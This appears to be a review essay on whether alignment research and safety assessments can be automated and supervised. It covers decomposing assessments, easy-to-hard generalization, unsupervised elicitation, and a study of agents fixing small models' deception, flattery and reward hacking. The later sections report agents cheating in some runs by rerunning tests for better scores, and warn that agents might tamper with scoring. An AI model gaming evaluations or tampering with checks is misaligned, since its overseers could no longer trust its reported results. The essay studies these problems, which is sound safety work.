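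If every part of a safety assessment matters, splitting it up helps only when each part is much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a reviewer judges whole assessments correctly 70% of the time. If an assessment splits into five parts and the reviewer judges each part correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, assuming mistakes are independent. To match the original 70%, the reviewer would need to be right about each part about 93% of the time.

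The requirement is looser for stable arguments, where one wrong judgement doesn't change the conclusion. But people who make the same mistake about every part of a stable argument will still reach the wrong conclusion.

Researchers could test whether judging an assessment in parts helps by using questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Non-experts would judge some assessments whole and others in parts, and researchers would compare both sets of verdicts with the experts' answers. If judging in parts didn't make the verdicts more accurate on these questions, it would be hard to justify using it where no expert knows the answer.

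### Training on easier tasks

Another approach is to train a system on easier tasks that people can check, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design better ones. But predicting those results won't teach the agent to find kinds of dishonesty that the tests miss. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that good writing by current models is encouraging evidence, because much writing is easy to supervise.

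Experiments on simpler questions have given mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had performed on them. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at distant ones, where it sometimes made a model worse. People's judgments of a question's difficulty were mostly a poor guide to how hard it was for the models, so a developer could misjudge how far a model must generalize from its training questions. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters. They also cite an earlier study in which training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones.

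Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests are often too kind. They tried several methods for getting a model to separate true answers from false ones without labels for the hard task. One method learned from simple comparisons of numbers and then had to recognise correct solutions to word problems. The researchers made the tests more realistic in three ways:

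- They added distracting features, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the solutions.
- They used training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, such as 99% harmless computer commands and 1% malicious ones.
- They mixed in political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the model would express less confidence about them.

No method worked reliably under any of these changes, and combining methods helped only partly. A safety assessment could easily involve all three problems, because most of a system's behaviour may be harmless, some questions may be unanswerable, and a model could learn what safety researchers believe instead of what is true. The experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so newer systems might do better.

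To find out whether training has carried over, a developer needs some hard tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training cutoff. The model could continue a project from the original notes, and the developer could compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. This would be a good test, but it can include only problems that people managed to solve. Assessing the model on problems people haven't solved would require either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge work on the hard tasks themselves.

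### The case for optimism

Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, took a much more hopeful view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic audits its models by having one AI system put them in difficult situations and another judge how they behave. By this measure, its models became much better aligned during 2025. Simple additions to their training reduced one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to essentially zero. Other problems, such as reward hacking, have been more persistent.

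Leike argues that people need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, but that they don't need to align a superhuman system themselves. They could understand the system's work because it would be at a human level in their own field. If the system lacked research taste, it could make up for this by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

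According to the essay, Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the company had labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

A reader replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do all the research, they may all make the same ones. Repeating an experiment many times protects against bad luck, but if the model makes the same poor choice each time, the repetitions are no better than ten studies with a shared assumption. The reader also pointed out that research involves small judgements throughout, so nobody can pick them out and check them separately.

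The two sides may partly have different kinds of research in mind. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, observes that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That record is some reason to trust human evaluation of experiments on existing models, but less reason to trust it for predictions about how a much more capable system will behave.

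### Automated researchers with a benchmark to aim at

AI agents have already done well at the more measurable kind of alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. Their score was based on how much of the possible improvement they achieved on each of several benchmarks:

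share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the shares by multiplying them and taking a root, so failing to improve on a single benchmark gave a method a score of zero.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which suggests that a good score on a single test can be misleading.

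Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the agents could try far more ideas for the same money.

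In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they had raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, using only about 2,400 training examples. This is impressive for a weaker system improving a stronger one, but the agents were trying to raise the score on that same audit, so it may overstate the improvement.

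The checks for side effects were also fairly loose. They used so few test questions that a model's score for general ability could drop by about 11 points without disqualifying the method. The small models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases. Another model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had repeated a test hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that agents more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

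In all of this work, people had already decided what counted as bad behaviour and how to measure it. The results are therefore good evidence that AI agents can correct known problems, but little evidence about whether agents could judge that a new system has no other problems. A failure too rare in today's models to justify a benchmark could become dangerous in a more capable model, and the agents would have no score to improve until somebody noticed it.
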